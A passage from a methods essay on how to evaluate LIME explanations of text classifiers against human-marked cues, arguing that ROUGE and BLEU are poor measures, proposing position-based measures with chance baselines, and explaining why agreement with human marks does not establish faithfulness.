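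The sample is also very small. The recall values are all multiples of 1/25, so only about 25 of the 200 posts show low self-esteem. ClinicalBERT found seven of them and BERT found fifteen. A few posts could easily change the order of the classifiers. PsychBERT's ROUGE for indicators is 0.2310, the same as on the first dataset. This may be a coincidence or another copying error, but its BLEU scores differ between the two tables.

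Garg and colleagues conclude from this test that BERT is more reliable than MentalBERT, because MentalBERT's explanations match the triggers about two and a half times as well as BERT's. But MentalBERT also matches the indicators better, 0.223 against 0.176, and the two ratios are almost equal. On the first dataset they preferred MentalBERT for its ratio, although BERT scored better on both indicators and triggers. The preferred model depends on which column is given the most weight, and the paper sets no rule for this in advance.

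Their general conclusion is more cautious. They find that the explanations align most closely with the indicators but still overlap considerably with triggers and consequences, and they call for training methods that move the models' attention towards the indicators. The closer alignment with indicators fits the ratios on the main dataset. But the scores do not establish that the overlap with triggers and consequences is considerable, since some of it would occur by chance and the study does not measure how much.

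Garg and colleagues also present LIME's words as the text on which the models' attention mechanism focuses, which is misleading because LIME never uses the attention weights. In the crisis study, Kshirsagar and colleagues tried both LIME and attention on one network, and the resulting seed words differed enough to change ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.41 to 0.54.

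## Choosing a better measure of agreement

ROUGE and BLEU are a poor choice even if a researcher only wants to measure how well LIME's words agree with the passages people marked, and not whether the explanations are faithful. Both metrics are meant for texts that can express the same content in different words. LIME's words and the marked passage come from the same post, so a researcher can compare them word by word.

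### How well ROUGE and BLEU track human judgement

Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations, taken from 34 papers. Reiter classes a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, one from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and a lower positive one as low. These categories come from medicine, where researchers ask whether a convenient measurement, such as the amount of virus in the blood, predicts how long and how well patients live.

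BLEU's correlations were mostly medium or high only when it was used to compare whole machine translation systems. They were poor for individual translations and for programs that generate other kinds of text. Even in translation they varied widely. In a yearly English-to-German news translation competition, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Reiter concludes that BLEU is suitable for quick checks while developing a translation system, but not for scoring individual texts or other types of system, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim. The review doesn't cover word lists, but they are even less like translations than the generated texts on which BLEU did badly.

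Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested how well automatic scores agree with human ratings of explanations. They asked people to explain three diagrams in their own words, including one that showed how a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Clinciu and colleagues discarded explanations with evenly split ratings, which left 142, and used top-rated explanations as the references. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the explanations correlates with the human ranking. BERTScore compares words by meaning, and BLEURT is a neural network trained to rate texts.

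| Score | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

All of these correlations are low on Reiter's scale, partly because the raters often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any score can match them. BERTScore and BLEURT also lead only modestly, since a correlation from 142 texts has a standard error of about 0.08. Clinciu and colleagues report that the two did better on all three diagrams, but on the second diagram ROUGE-2 correlated slightly better with clarity than either did (0.24, against 0.23 and 0.22).

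Word-overlap scores can rank a bad explanation above a good one, as two explanations of the same diagram show. "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" got median ratings of 2 and 1.5. A clear explanation of how harvest and subsidies determine the cost, and the cost determines whether people buy, got 7 and 7. The bad one still scores higher on ROUGE-1 (0.36 against 0.25), BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L. BERTScore is 0.20 for both. BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2 rank the two correctly, but both scores are only 0.09 for the good one and 0 for the bad one. BLEURT also ranks them correctly, with 0.51 for the good one and 0.30 for the bad one.

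These explanations were free text, and a good free-text explanation may share no words with the reference. LIME can't paraphrase, because it only lists words from the post. So the study is evidence against using ROUGE and BLEU to score written explanations, but it doesn't show that BERTScore is the right replacement for scoring LIME.

### Matching words by position

If we number the words of the post in the running example, the cue and LIME's list become two sets of positions.

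| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | my | friends | are | out | tonight | and | i | feel | alone | and | lonely | again |
| Cue | | | | | | | | x | x | x | x | |
| LIME's list | | x | | | | | x | x | x | | x | |

Three words are in both sets, two only in the list, one only in the cue, and six in neither. A translation and its reference have no shared positions, so BLEU has to compare strings of words. Comparing positions requires no stemming or smoothing, and gives the same result whether the researcher prints the list by weight or in the order of the post.

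Scoring by position also determines how to count repeated words. By default, LIME gives both occurrences of "and" a single weight, so a list that includes "and" covers positions 6 and 10, but only position 10 is in the cue. The eight-word list from the earlier table, which ends in "my" and "and", had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67. Scored by position, it covers nine words, four of them in the cue, and its F1 is 0.62.

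Some datasets store the cue only as text, so the researcher first has to find it in the post. The search fails when annotators changed the wording, as with "Social awkward", and the match is ambiguous when the same words occur twice. LIME and the dataset may also split words differently, for example at apostrophes, but comparing character positions avoids this problem.

### Four measures on the running example

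| Measure | Calculation | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| token F1 | 2 · 3/(5 + 4) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| intersection over union | 3/(5 + 4 − 3) | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) | 0.47 | 0 |
| average precision, five listed words | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 0)/4 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

**Token F1** is the F1 of the two sets of positions. When no word occurs twice, it equals ROUGE-1 F1, so it has the same chance level, and the same ceiling when the list is longer or shorter than the cue. Its advantage is that there is only one way to compute it for a single text. DeYoung and colleagues use it in *ERASER* for explanations that either select a word or don't.

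**Intersection over union** (IoU) divides the number of words shared by two sets by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. For a single post it equals F1/(2 − F1), so it always ranks two lists in the same order as F1. It becomes a different measure when researchers apply it to whole passages with a threshold. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted passage as a match if its IoU with a marked passage is more than 0.5, then compute F1 from the matches. They consider exact matching too harsh because one extra word would prevent a match, even though it usually wouldn't change the meaning.

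The threshold is unsuitable for word lists. LIME's list has three separate pieces, "friends", "i feel alone" and "lonely", whose IoUs with the cue are 0, 0.40 and 0.25. A match requires an IoU above 0.5, so none of them matches and the score is 0. Treating the whole list as one piece also gives a score of 0, because its IoU is exactly 0.5.

The two measures can also rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues used film reviews to compare two versions of a model that selects words and classifies the text from those words alone. The version trained on human marks had a token F1 of 0.285 and a passage F1 of 0.124. The version trained without marks had a higher token F1, 0.322, but a passage F1 of only 0.012, probably because the words it selected were scattered. The version trained on marks is therefore the better choice for a researcher who needs readable passages, but not for one who only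 cares which words are selected.

**Cohen's kappa** can treat the list and the cue as the marks of two annotators, who here agree on nine of twelve words. If the same list and cue came from a post of 130 words, F1 would still be 0.67, but kappa would rise from 0.47 to 0.65, because a list is much less likely to include three cue words by chance in a long post. This makes kappa the better choice for comparing datasets with different post lengths. Kappa still depends on list length, though. A ten-word list that contains all four cue words in the long post has a kappa of only 0.55.

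Kappa also lets us compare LIME directly with people. Ana marked the cue in the running example. Her kappa is 0.57 with Ben and 0.33 with Cleo, so LIME's 0.47 with her falls between the two.

**Average precision** is the only one of the four measures that uses the order of LIME's weights. The researcher goes down the ranking and, at each cue word, calculates the share of words so far that belong to the cue. "Lonely" and "alone" give 1/1 and 2/2, and "feel", in fourth place, gives 3/4. The fourth cue word, "and", isn't in the ranking and counts as 0. The average over the four cue words is 0.69.

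If LIME had ranked the same five words in the order friends, i, lonely, alone, feel, average precision would be 0.36, while the other three measures would not change. Unlike ROUGE-L, average precision is higher when LIME gives the largest weights to cue words.

The researcher can also avoid choosing k by ranking every word in the post. The word "and" then ties with "my" for seventh place. Its two occurrences bring the number of words so far to nine, so it contributes 4/9 and average precision rises to 0.80. Words with negative weights go to the bottom of this ranking. Sorting by the absolute size of the weights instead would put "out" third and lower average precision to 0.74.

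I would use average precision over the full ranking as the main measure for LIME. It can't measure how well people agree with each other, though, because annotators don't rank the words they mark. Comparing LIME with a second annotator therefore requires token F1 or kappa, which need a value of k. For deletion tests, DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human marks in the dataset. This rule also works here, and unlike a k chosen for each post, it doesn't reveal how many words the annotators marked in that post.

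### What average precision showed for LIME

DeYoung and colleagues scored word rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the list grows from the top-ranked word to the whole text. This area is commonly computed as average precision. LIME's scores ranged from 0.014 on reports of medical trials to 0.544 on commonsense questions, but random rankings had nearly the same range, from 0.014 to 0.594. LIME clearly beat a random ranking only on e-SNLI, where it scored 0.513 against 0.357. The marks in e-SNLI are single words, which suit a ranking of influential words better than the marked sentences in most of the other datasets.

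Random rankings score so differently because the share of marked words differs. For a text of n words with L of them marked, the expected average precision of a random ranking is

(1/n) · [Hₙ + (L − 1)(n − Hₙ)/(n − 1)], with Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For long texts, the formula gives a value close to L/n, the share of marked words. For the twelve words of the running example it gives 0.46, so LIME's 0.80 over the full ranking is less impressive than it looks. For the commonsense questions, which have about 28 words with 7 marked, it gives about 0.34. The published 0.594 is so much higher that this row is hard to interpret.

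Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, averaged average precision over all texts in a dataset, which gives mean average precision (MAP):

MAP = (1/N) · Σ AP(wᵢ, ωᵢ)

Here N is the number of texts, wᵢ the human marks on text i, and ωᵢ the attribution for the label the annotators gave the text, even if the classifier chose another. They also ran each explanation method on untrained copies of the classifiers, with random weights. The table shows their results for LIME on BERT, next to the chance level from the formula above.

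| Dataset | Words per text | Marked words | Chance level (formula) | Random ranking | LIME, untrained | LIME, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.297 | 0.264 | 0.465 |
| film reviews | 835 | 56 | 0.07 | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.127 |
| tweets | 21 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.573 | 0.570 | 0.745 |

The formula comes close to the measured chance level even though it uses only average lengths. LIME scores about 0.17 above a random ranking on both tweets and e-SNLI, although its score for tweets is much higher. The margin on film reviews is much smaller.

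On the untrained classifier, LIME does no better than chance, so its agreement with people depends on what BERT learned in training. This isn't true of every method. Atanasova and colleagues also tested a method that scores words by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to a word's vector would change the output. For a recurrent network on film reviews, this method scored 0.108 after training and 0.106 before, while a random ranking scored 0.079. Nearly all of its margin over chance was therefore present before training. A reader who saw only the trained network's score would have credited the network with focusing on the right words.

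LIME was rarely the method that agreed best with people. On BERT, the best gradient-based method scored 0.624 on e-SNLI, 0.193 on film reviews and 0.774 on tweets.

### Measures of meaning

Another approach gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

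cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Saxena, Garg and Ansari (2022), in *Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data*, used this approach on Reddit posts. They trained four neural networks to identify the cause of a writer's distress, such as work, relationships or medication, and compared LIME's top words with the passages annotators had marked. They represented each text by the average of its word embeddings.

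The resulting similarities for LIME look high, from 0.75 to 0.90. But posts in which annotators found no cause scored about 0.78, even though Saxena and colleagues describe the words LIME picked for them as random. For two of the four networks, these posts scored higher than those for medication (0.75).

A simplified calculation shows why averaging has this effect. Suppose every word's embedding consists of a component that all words share and an equally large component of its own, at right angles to everything else. Two different words then have a cosine similarity of 0.50. If we average five words on one side and four on the other, the shared component keeps its size while the individual ones largely cancel out. With no word in common, the similarity is

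1/√((1 + 1/5)(1 + 1/4)) = 0.82

With three words in common, as in the running example, it is 0.94. A good list then scores only 0.12 higher than a useless one, and a reader who expects useless lists to score near 0 will be misled.

Word mover's distance avoids averaging. It treats the list as a quantity of material spread evenly over its words and asks how far the material must travel to become the cue:

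WMD = minimum of Σ Tᵢⱼ · c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is the distance between the embeddings of list word i and cue word j, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight moved from i to j. Each of the k list words starts with weight 1/k, and each of the L cue words must end with weight 1/L. In the running example, the fifths on "lonely", "alone" and "feel" can stay where they are, at a distance of zero. The fifths on "friends" and "i" have to move, mostly to "and", the one cue word not in the list.

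This measure separated the posts more clearly. A lower distance means closer agreement, and for all four networks, LIME's words were further from the marked text in posts without a cause (1.02 to 1.04) than in any other category (0.82 to 0.90). No fixed distance corresponds to random word choice, so these scores also need a baseline.

Saxena and colleagues chose embeddings over exact matching because the lists and the marked passages differ in length. Token F1 and average precision can also handle different lengths, without the problem that embeddings introduced. Saxena and colleagues found that the medication category scored low on cosine similarity, and they attributed this to medical terms that need embeddings trained on medical text. Matching by position doesn't depend on the quality of an embedding, so a drug name that LIME lists counts if the annotators marked the same word.

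The more serious problem is that an embedding measure can give credit for words that the model did not use. Consider the invented post "i feel sad and my sister is unhappy too". The annotators mark "sad", because it describes the writer, but the classifier relies on "unhappy", which describes the sister. Matching by position counts this as a miss. An embedding measure gives nearly full credit, so it hides the kind of error that the comparison should reveal. Opposites such as "happy" and "sad" can also get credit, because they occur in similar contexts.

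BERTScore finds the most similar reference word for each candidate word and averages these similarities to get precision, then does the reverse for recall. Its embeddings come from BERT and depend on the surrounding words, which helps with sentences because "left" means different things in "left out" and "left hand". A LIME list lacks this sentence context. In "lonely, alone, friends, feel, i", the words around "lonely" depend on how the list was sorted, so a different order would change the embedding of "lonely".

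### Explanations that a language model writes

Measures of meaning are more useful when a model explains a decision in its own words. The explanation "the writer has nobody to spend the evening with" shares no words with "feel alone and lonely", so its token F1 would be 0, but BERTScore or BLEURT can capture some of the similarity. Given the low correlations that Clinciu and colleagues found, a researcher should also have people rate a sample of the explanations.

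Some researchers avoid the problem by having the model copy its explanation from the post. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, call such explanations extractive and freely worded ones abstractive. They chose extractive explanations partly to measure overlap with the marked passages. Since a language model can invent a quotation, the researcher has to check that the passage occurs in the post. After that, its positions are known and the measures for word lists apply.

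In *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2024) ran this check automatically. Their system classifies paragraphs of privacy policies and copies out the passage that supports each label. They compared these passages with the text that legal experts had marked. They did the same with the words LIME selected for PrivBERT, a version of BERT adapted to privacy policies. They measured overlap as the IoU of the words in the two texts.

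| Overlap with the experts' marks | Copied passages | LIME's words for PrivBERT | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 57.9% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| 10% to 50% | 33.3% | 62.9% | 37.9% |
| less than 10% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 45.9% |

How much better LIME does than chance depends on the overlap threshold. In the first row it is barely better, but 81% of LIME's lists overlap with the marks by at least 10%, compared with 54% of the random passages. Length accounts for part of the result. Silva and colleagues note that LIME's words never exceeded about 150 characters in total, while the experts' marks could be much longer. A list of ten words can't have an IoU above 0.4 with a passage of 25 words, even if all ten are in it.

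The random baseline also suits only the system that copies passages, because it consists of unbroken passages of realistic length. LIME picks out scattered words, so it needs a baseline of the same number of random words. Unlike PrivBERT, the copying system was also trained on the experts' marks. The figures show that the copied passages resemble those marks, but they are weak evidence that PrivBERT relies on the wrong words.

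### Current practice

Recent work ranges from very simple counts to standard toolkits. In *A Benchmark Dataset And LLMs Comparison For NFR Classification With Explainable AI*, Sakib, Akib and colleagues (2025) trained six language models to sort software requirements into categories such as security and usability. They marked keywords in 80 sentences by hand and checked whether LIME's words matched. In their example of a hit, LIME gives the marked word the highest weight, while in their example of a miss, the marked word "process" comes second, behind "format". Their measure is in effect precision computed on LIME's top word alone.

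Phi-3 had 79 hits out of 80 and RoBERTa had 72, although their F1 scores as classifiers were 0.86 and 0.30. A measure that gives a poor classifier 90% is little help in comparing good ones, and the leading models differ by only one or two sentences. Average precision would at least have reflected that "process" ranked second.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python toolkit that runs LIME and seven other explanation methods on the same classifier. For plausibility, it computes the three measures from *ERASER*: token F1, passage F1 with the 0.5 threshold, and the area under the precision-recall curve. It includes human-marked datasets (film reviews, hate speech and e-SNLI), and users can add their own. In a test on film reviews, SHAP did best on plausibility, while a different method did best on faithfulness. With such a toolkit, the standard measures take no more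 work than ROUGE, so convenience is no longer a reason to use a summarisation score.

The choice of measure depends on the form of the explanation and of the human marks. To interpret any score in the table below, readers also need the score expected by chance on the same texts and, where several people marked them, the level of agreement between those people.

| Explanation | Human marks | Suitable measure |
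|---|---|---|
| LIME weights for all words | words or short passages | average precision |
| LIME word list with fixed k | words or short passages | token F1, or kappa if post lengths differ |
| LIME word list | whole sentences | precision alone, since a short list can't cover a sentence |
| passage copied from the post | passages | token F1, and passage F1 with a threshold |
| explanation in free wording | a written reference | BERTScore or BLEURT, with human ratings of a sample |

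## Why agreement with human marks does not establish faithfulness

Average precision, compared with its chance level, is a sound measure of how well LIME's words agree with the words people marked. Researchers usually want to go further and conclude from such a score that the explanation is accurate or that the classifier decides for good reasons. Kshirsagar and colleagues, for example, note at the end of their crisis study that their best models produce explanations similar to those of human annotators. They expect this similarity to help build the trust people need before they use the models.

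### The inference and its premises

The reasoning rests on three premises.

1. The cue is the right evidence for the label.
2. A good classifier relies on the right evidence.
3. LIME lists the words that the classifier relies on.

If all three are true, LIME's list for a good classifier will match the cue. But researchers start from the match and conclude that the classifier is good and the list is accurate. That conclusion doesn't follow, because several other things can also produce a match.

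### One score, three unknowns

We can write an overlap score as

score = overlap(E(f, x), H(x, y))

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a standard such as human marks depends only on the post and its label. The marks stay the same whichever classifier the researcher tests. The classifier affects the score only through the explanation method, and it is uncertain whether that method describes the classifier accurately.

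In the running example, the cue is "feel alone and lonely". Suppose one classifier relies on "alone" and "lonely", and another relies on "again". An explanation method may correctly or incorrectly report which words either classifier relies on.

| The classifier relies on | The explanation is | Words listed | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alone, lonely | true | alone, lonely | 0.67 |
| alone, lonely | false | tonight | 0 |
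| again | true | again | 0 |
| again | false | alone, lonely | 0.67 |

A score of 0.67 is equally consistent with a faithful explanation of a sound classifier and an unfaithful explanation of a bad one. A score of 0 could come from an unfaithful explanation of a sound classifier or a faithful explanation of a bad one.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, pointed out that when an explanation scores poorly, we don't know whether the explanation or the model is responsible. The table shows that we also don't know whether either is responsible for a good score.

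The score also depends on a third unknown, the human marks. If a classifier relies on "friends" and the explanation correctly lists that word, the explanation scores 0 against Ana's marks, which are the cue in the running example. The same explanation of the same classifier scores 0.29 against Cleo's marks, because Cleo marked "friends are out" as well as the cue.

Published comparisons have the same problem. In the crisis study, the phrases expanded from LIME's words scored 0.432 for a logistic regression and 0.536 for a recurrent network with attention. These two scores alone can't explain the gap. The network may rely more on the phrases that people marked, or LIME may describe one classifier better than the other. The gap may also partly reflect that the network recognised 69% of the crisis messages, while the regression recognised 53%.

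### A lookup that never queries the classifier

A very simple program can produce the last row of the table, though the row may look contrived. Suppose a classifier returns a loneliness probability of 0.94 if the post contains "again" and 0.06 if it doesn't. It could have learned this from training data in which lonely writers often used the word, just as the newsgroup classifier learned to rely on "Posting".

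The true explanation of the model's decision is the word "again". LIME would find it, since Mardaoui and Garreau's results imply a weight of about 0.88 for "again" and about 0 for every other word. But "again" isn't in the cue, so the true explanation scores 0 on every variant of ROUGE and BLEU without smoothing.

A program could return whichever words from a fixed list, such as "lonely", "alone" and "isolated", occur in the post, without ever running the classifier. For this post it returns "alone lonely". Both words are in the cue, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, which is also the F1 of LIME's five-word list for the original classifier. Matching by position gives the same result, so a better measure of agreement doesn't solve the problem. The program would get 0.67 on this post for any other classifier, including one that guesses at random, so its score can't be evidence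 about the classifier.

A fixed list length also distorts the score. If the researcher asks LIME for five words, it returns "again" and four others with weights near 0. If ties are broken at random, those four are drawn from ten words, of which four are in the cue. On average, 1.6 of the words drawn match the cue, so the expected F1 is 2 × 1.6/(5 + 4) = 0.36, all of it from words that the classifier ignores.

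LIME is not a fixed word list. Its agreement with people fell to chance on the untrained BERT that Atanasova and colleagues tested, whereas a fixed word list would have scored as well as on the trained model. The score on the trained model alone does not show this difference.

Sathvik and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on the annotators' cues. These models did not use MentalBERT, so their high scores are not evidence of why MentalBERT made its predictions.

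*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* extends this point to language models that explain human choices, and requires evidence that rules out a model giving convincing reasons without tracking what caused the decision. If such a model could pass the same test, passing it supports only the weaker claim that the reasons are convincing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find a similar gap in a newer tool that translates a model's internal states into English. A description can be good enough to reconstruct a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

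### When the coefficients are the model

The crisis study contains a comparison in which we know what the classifier uses. As a baseline, Kshirsagar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on single words. Its output is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ βⱼnⱼ)))

where nⱼ is the number of times word j occurs in the message, βⱼ is the coefficient of that word and b is a constant. The classifier consists of nothing else, so an explanation read off the coefficients can't misrepresent it in the way that an approximation can.

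They chose one set of seed words for the explanations by taking the words in the message with the largest coefficients, and the other by using LIME. They then expanded both sets into phrases by the same rule.

| Seed words chosen by | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coefficients | 0.358 | 0.590 | 0.396 | 0.289 |
| LIME | 0.409 | 0.610 | 0.432 | 0.311 |

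LIME's approximation of the classifier scored higher than the classifier's own coefficients. Kshirsagar and colleagues explain this by saying that LIME is tuned to the individual message and the coefficients to the training data.

That explanation works only for repeated words. Suppose "lonely" has a coefficient of 1.2 and "alone" one of 0.8, and each occurs once. If a LIME sample contains "lonely" but not "alone", swapping the two words gives a sample that is equally likely and equally close to the original, but the classifier gives it a lower probability. This holds for every such pair, so with enough samples LIME must give "lonely" the larger weight. For words that occur once, LIME's ranking approaches the ranking by coefficient. If "alone" occurs twice, it contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and overtakes "lonely" in LIME's ranking, but not in the ranking by coefficient.

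The other possible causes of the gap are unrelated to how well either method explains the classifier. LIME's random sampling can change the order of words with similar weights. The two methods may also treat words with negative weights differently, which matters here because the logistic regression missed 47% of the crisis messages, and words that lowered the probability may have ranked high in those messages.

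The phrase expansion picks the sentence with the most seeds, so changing a single seed can move the explanation to another sentence and greatly change the score. For a message about bullying and self-harm, the annotated phrase was "I've started cutting". LIME's seeds led to the word "cutting", while the coefficients led to a sentence about insults at school that shares no word with the annotated phrase.

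The gap of 0.036 is also small for 200 messages. It is about one standard error if the scores of single messages vary as widely as the earlier calculation for this study assumed. The result is therefore weak evidence that LIME's phrases match the marks better, but it still illustrates how ROUGE rewards agreement with the marks. A test of faithfulness should not rank an approximation above the model's own coefficients unless the approximation corrects something, such as the neglect of repeated words. ROUGE would rank the approximation higher whenever its errors fell on words that people had marked.

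### The case for keeping human judgement out

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement of how good an explanation is. People can't tell from an explanation whether it is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations for a test set the way annotators supply correct labels. People can only give their opinion of what counts as good evidence, so agreement with their marks measures plausibility.

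They also exclude the texts' correct labels. An explanation method should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a test that relies on correct labels favours explanations of what the model should have done. Overlap with a cue depends on both kinds of human input, because annotators mark the cue as evidence for the correct label.

In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will take it for the model's reasoning and act on it. An implausible explanation would make the judge suspicious.

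Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

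Several later papers reach similar conclusions about human marks. *QUACKIE* (2020) states that every evaluation against human-annotated evidence is by construction biased towards plausibility. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, uses human marks but objects to calling agreement with them "accuracy", because the marks may reflect only the reasoning of the people who made them.

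The argument does not apply when researchers know what a model uses, either because the model is as simple as a logistic regression or because they planted a shortcut in its training data. They can then check an explanation against what they know, without asking whether the listed words look like good evidence. Akhavan Rahnama considers comparison with simple, interpretable models the only evaluation that avoids the blame problem, although it also has limits.

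Jacovi and Goldberg want measures of degree that show for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. They don't demand perfect faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong for some inputs, so a counterexample is easy to find.

### Do the marked words suffice for a model?

The inference also requires that a good classifier relies on the words people mark. Researchers can test this without LIME by measuring how far the classifier's predicted probability falls when they keep only the marked words (sufficiency) or remove them (comprehensiveness).

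In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan did this for six datasets and four kinds of classifier. In their examples, the results for human marks differ widely. The table gives their results as drops in probability.

| Text | Marked words | Fall with only the marks left | Fall with the marks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| encyclopedia entry on an album, with a claim about its release year | omit the album's title | 0.995 | 0.224 |
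| comment with two personal attacks | omit one of the attacks | 0 | 0.001 |
| "A man sits on a couch …", then "The man is laying down …" | "sits", "laying" | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| friendly comment without an attack | none | 0.029 | 0 |

In the album example, the annotators left out a word that the classifier needed. In the comment with two attacks, the marked attack is enough for the classifier to reach its decision, but it isn't necessary because the unmarked attack leads to the same decision. The marks for the man on the couch look right to a person, and Carton and colleagues attribute the failure to the classifier not having learned the expected contrast. In the friendly comment, an empty set of marks appears almost perfect because the classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text.

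The marked text alone was not reliably sufficient across the datasets. For RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, the average fall when only the marked text was left was 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. In five of the six datasets, the marked text was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for a logistic regression or a random forest. This seems to contradict the idea that better models rely more on human evidence.

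Much of that contrast, however, comes from how confident the classifiers are. If a logistic regression gives its chosen label a probability of 0.6, that probability can't fall far. Carton and colleagues therefore compared each fall with the fall for an empty text, and the apparent advantage of the weaker models disappeared. Sufficiency still varies widely between models, datasets and even labels.

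The marks did better when measured by accuracy. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa classified texts more accurately from the marked words alone than from the full text, though in some cases only after training on marked words. On MultiRC, accuracy rose even though the predicted probability fell. The marked words are therefore often enough for a correct classification, but a classifier that can succeed with them alone may not use them when it has the full text.

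Removing the marked words lowered RoBERTa's probability by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, so those words mattered, but the rest of the text often supported the same decision. In the three datasets of single texts, the marked words were also redundant, so removing only some of them had little effect. A faithful explanation may therefore list only some of the marked words, along with unmarked words that support the decision equally well, and get a mediocre overlap score.

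*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025) repeats the test with four small language models of similar size: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. Its six datasets cover tasks such as recognising arguments, hate speech and film review sentiment. When only the marked words were left, BERT's probability for the correct label mostly fell. ModernBERT's mostly rose, which suggests that the unmarked words had been lowering it. Both models were given the same texts and marks, so whether the marked words suffice depends on the model.

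How well human-marked words suffice for a model's prediction also depends on how researchers combine the marks. For hate speech, the words that at least one annotator marked sufficed better than the words that all annotators marked, for all four models. Words that only some annotators marked evidently carry some of the information that models use.

Surprisingly, models in the study tended to be right more often on texts where the unmarked words contributed most. This is partly arithmetic, because the probability of the correct label can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, and in a task with two labels the model was then right. The result is therefore weak evidence that good decisions depend on context. The differences between models are better evidence against a single standard for what a good classifier should use.

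### What agreement is good for

Agreement with human marks can still be useful. If an explanation is meant to highlight the passage that a crisis responder should read first, agreement measures something close to that goal, whatever parts of the text the classifier used.

Convincing explanations can mislead. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports a study in which 136 participants saw correct and incorrect answers to questions, explained by human or machine highlights. The machine highlights came from two methods other than LIME and overlapped with the human ones by 21%. Participants found the machine highlights less helpful, but their ratings of satisfaction, trust and helpfulness correlated negatively with their performance. The paper suggests this is because a good argument for a wrong answer makes the error harder to notice.

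*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility and faithfulness are not enough to make an explanation useful, because its usefulness also depends on what people take the highlighted words to mean. For instance, a reader of LIME's list may assume that the classifier understood "alone" as a statement about the writer, when only the word's presence affected the prediction.

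Agreement can also test the classifier, provided that other evidence has established the third premise, that the explanation method is accurate for this kind of classifier. If LIME then lists "again" where the annotators marked "feel alone and lonely", the researcher has good reason to suspect a shortcut. Researchers can use human marks to search thousands of posts for such cases, but a person still has to read the flagged posts, because the classifier may have used good evidence that nobody marked.

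A third use of the marks is to train classifiers. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, an extra training objective pushed the models' attention towards the marked words. This raised BERT's F1 for recognising arguments by 14% on unfamiliar topics, from 0.69 to 0.79, but by only 1% on familiar ones. Pythia's F1 fell by 7% on both. Across all models and tasks, average performance improved in 27 of 56 combinations, so the benefit is not dependable.

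Such training weakens agreement as evidence, because a model can learn to produce explanations that match the marks without changing how it decides. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using images with planted shortcuts and marks that outlined the object to recognise. Training the model to keep its explanations within the outline raised the share of the attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points. Using the outlines to change the training images instead, for example by showing the model only the object, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

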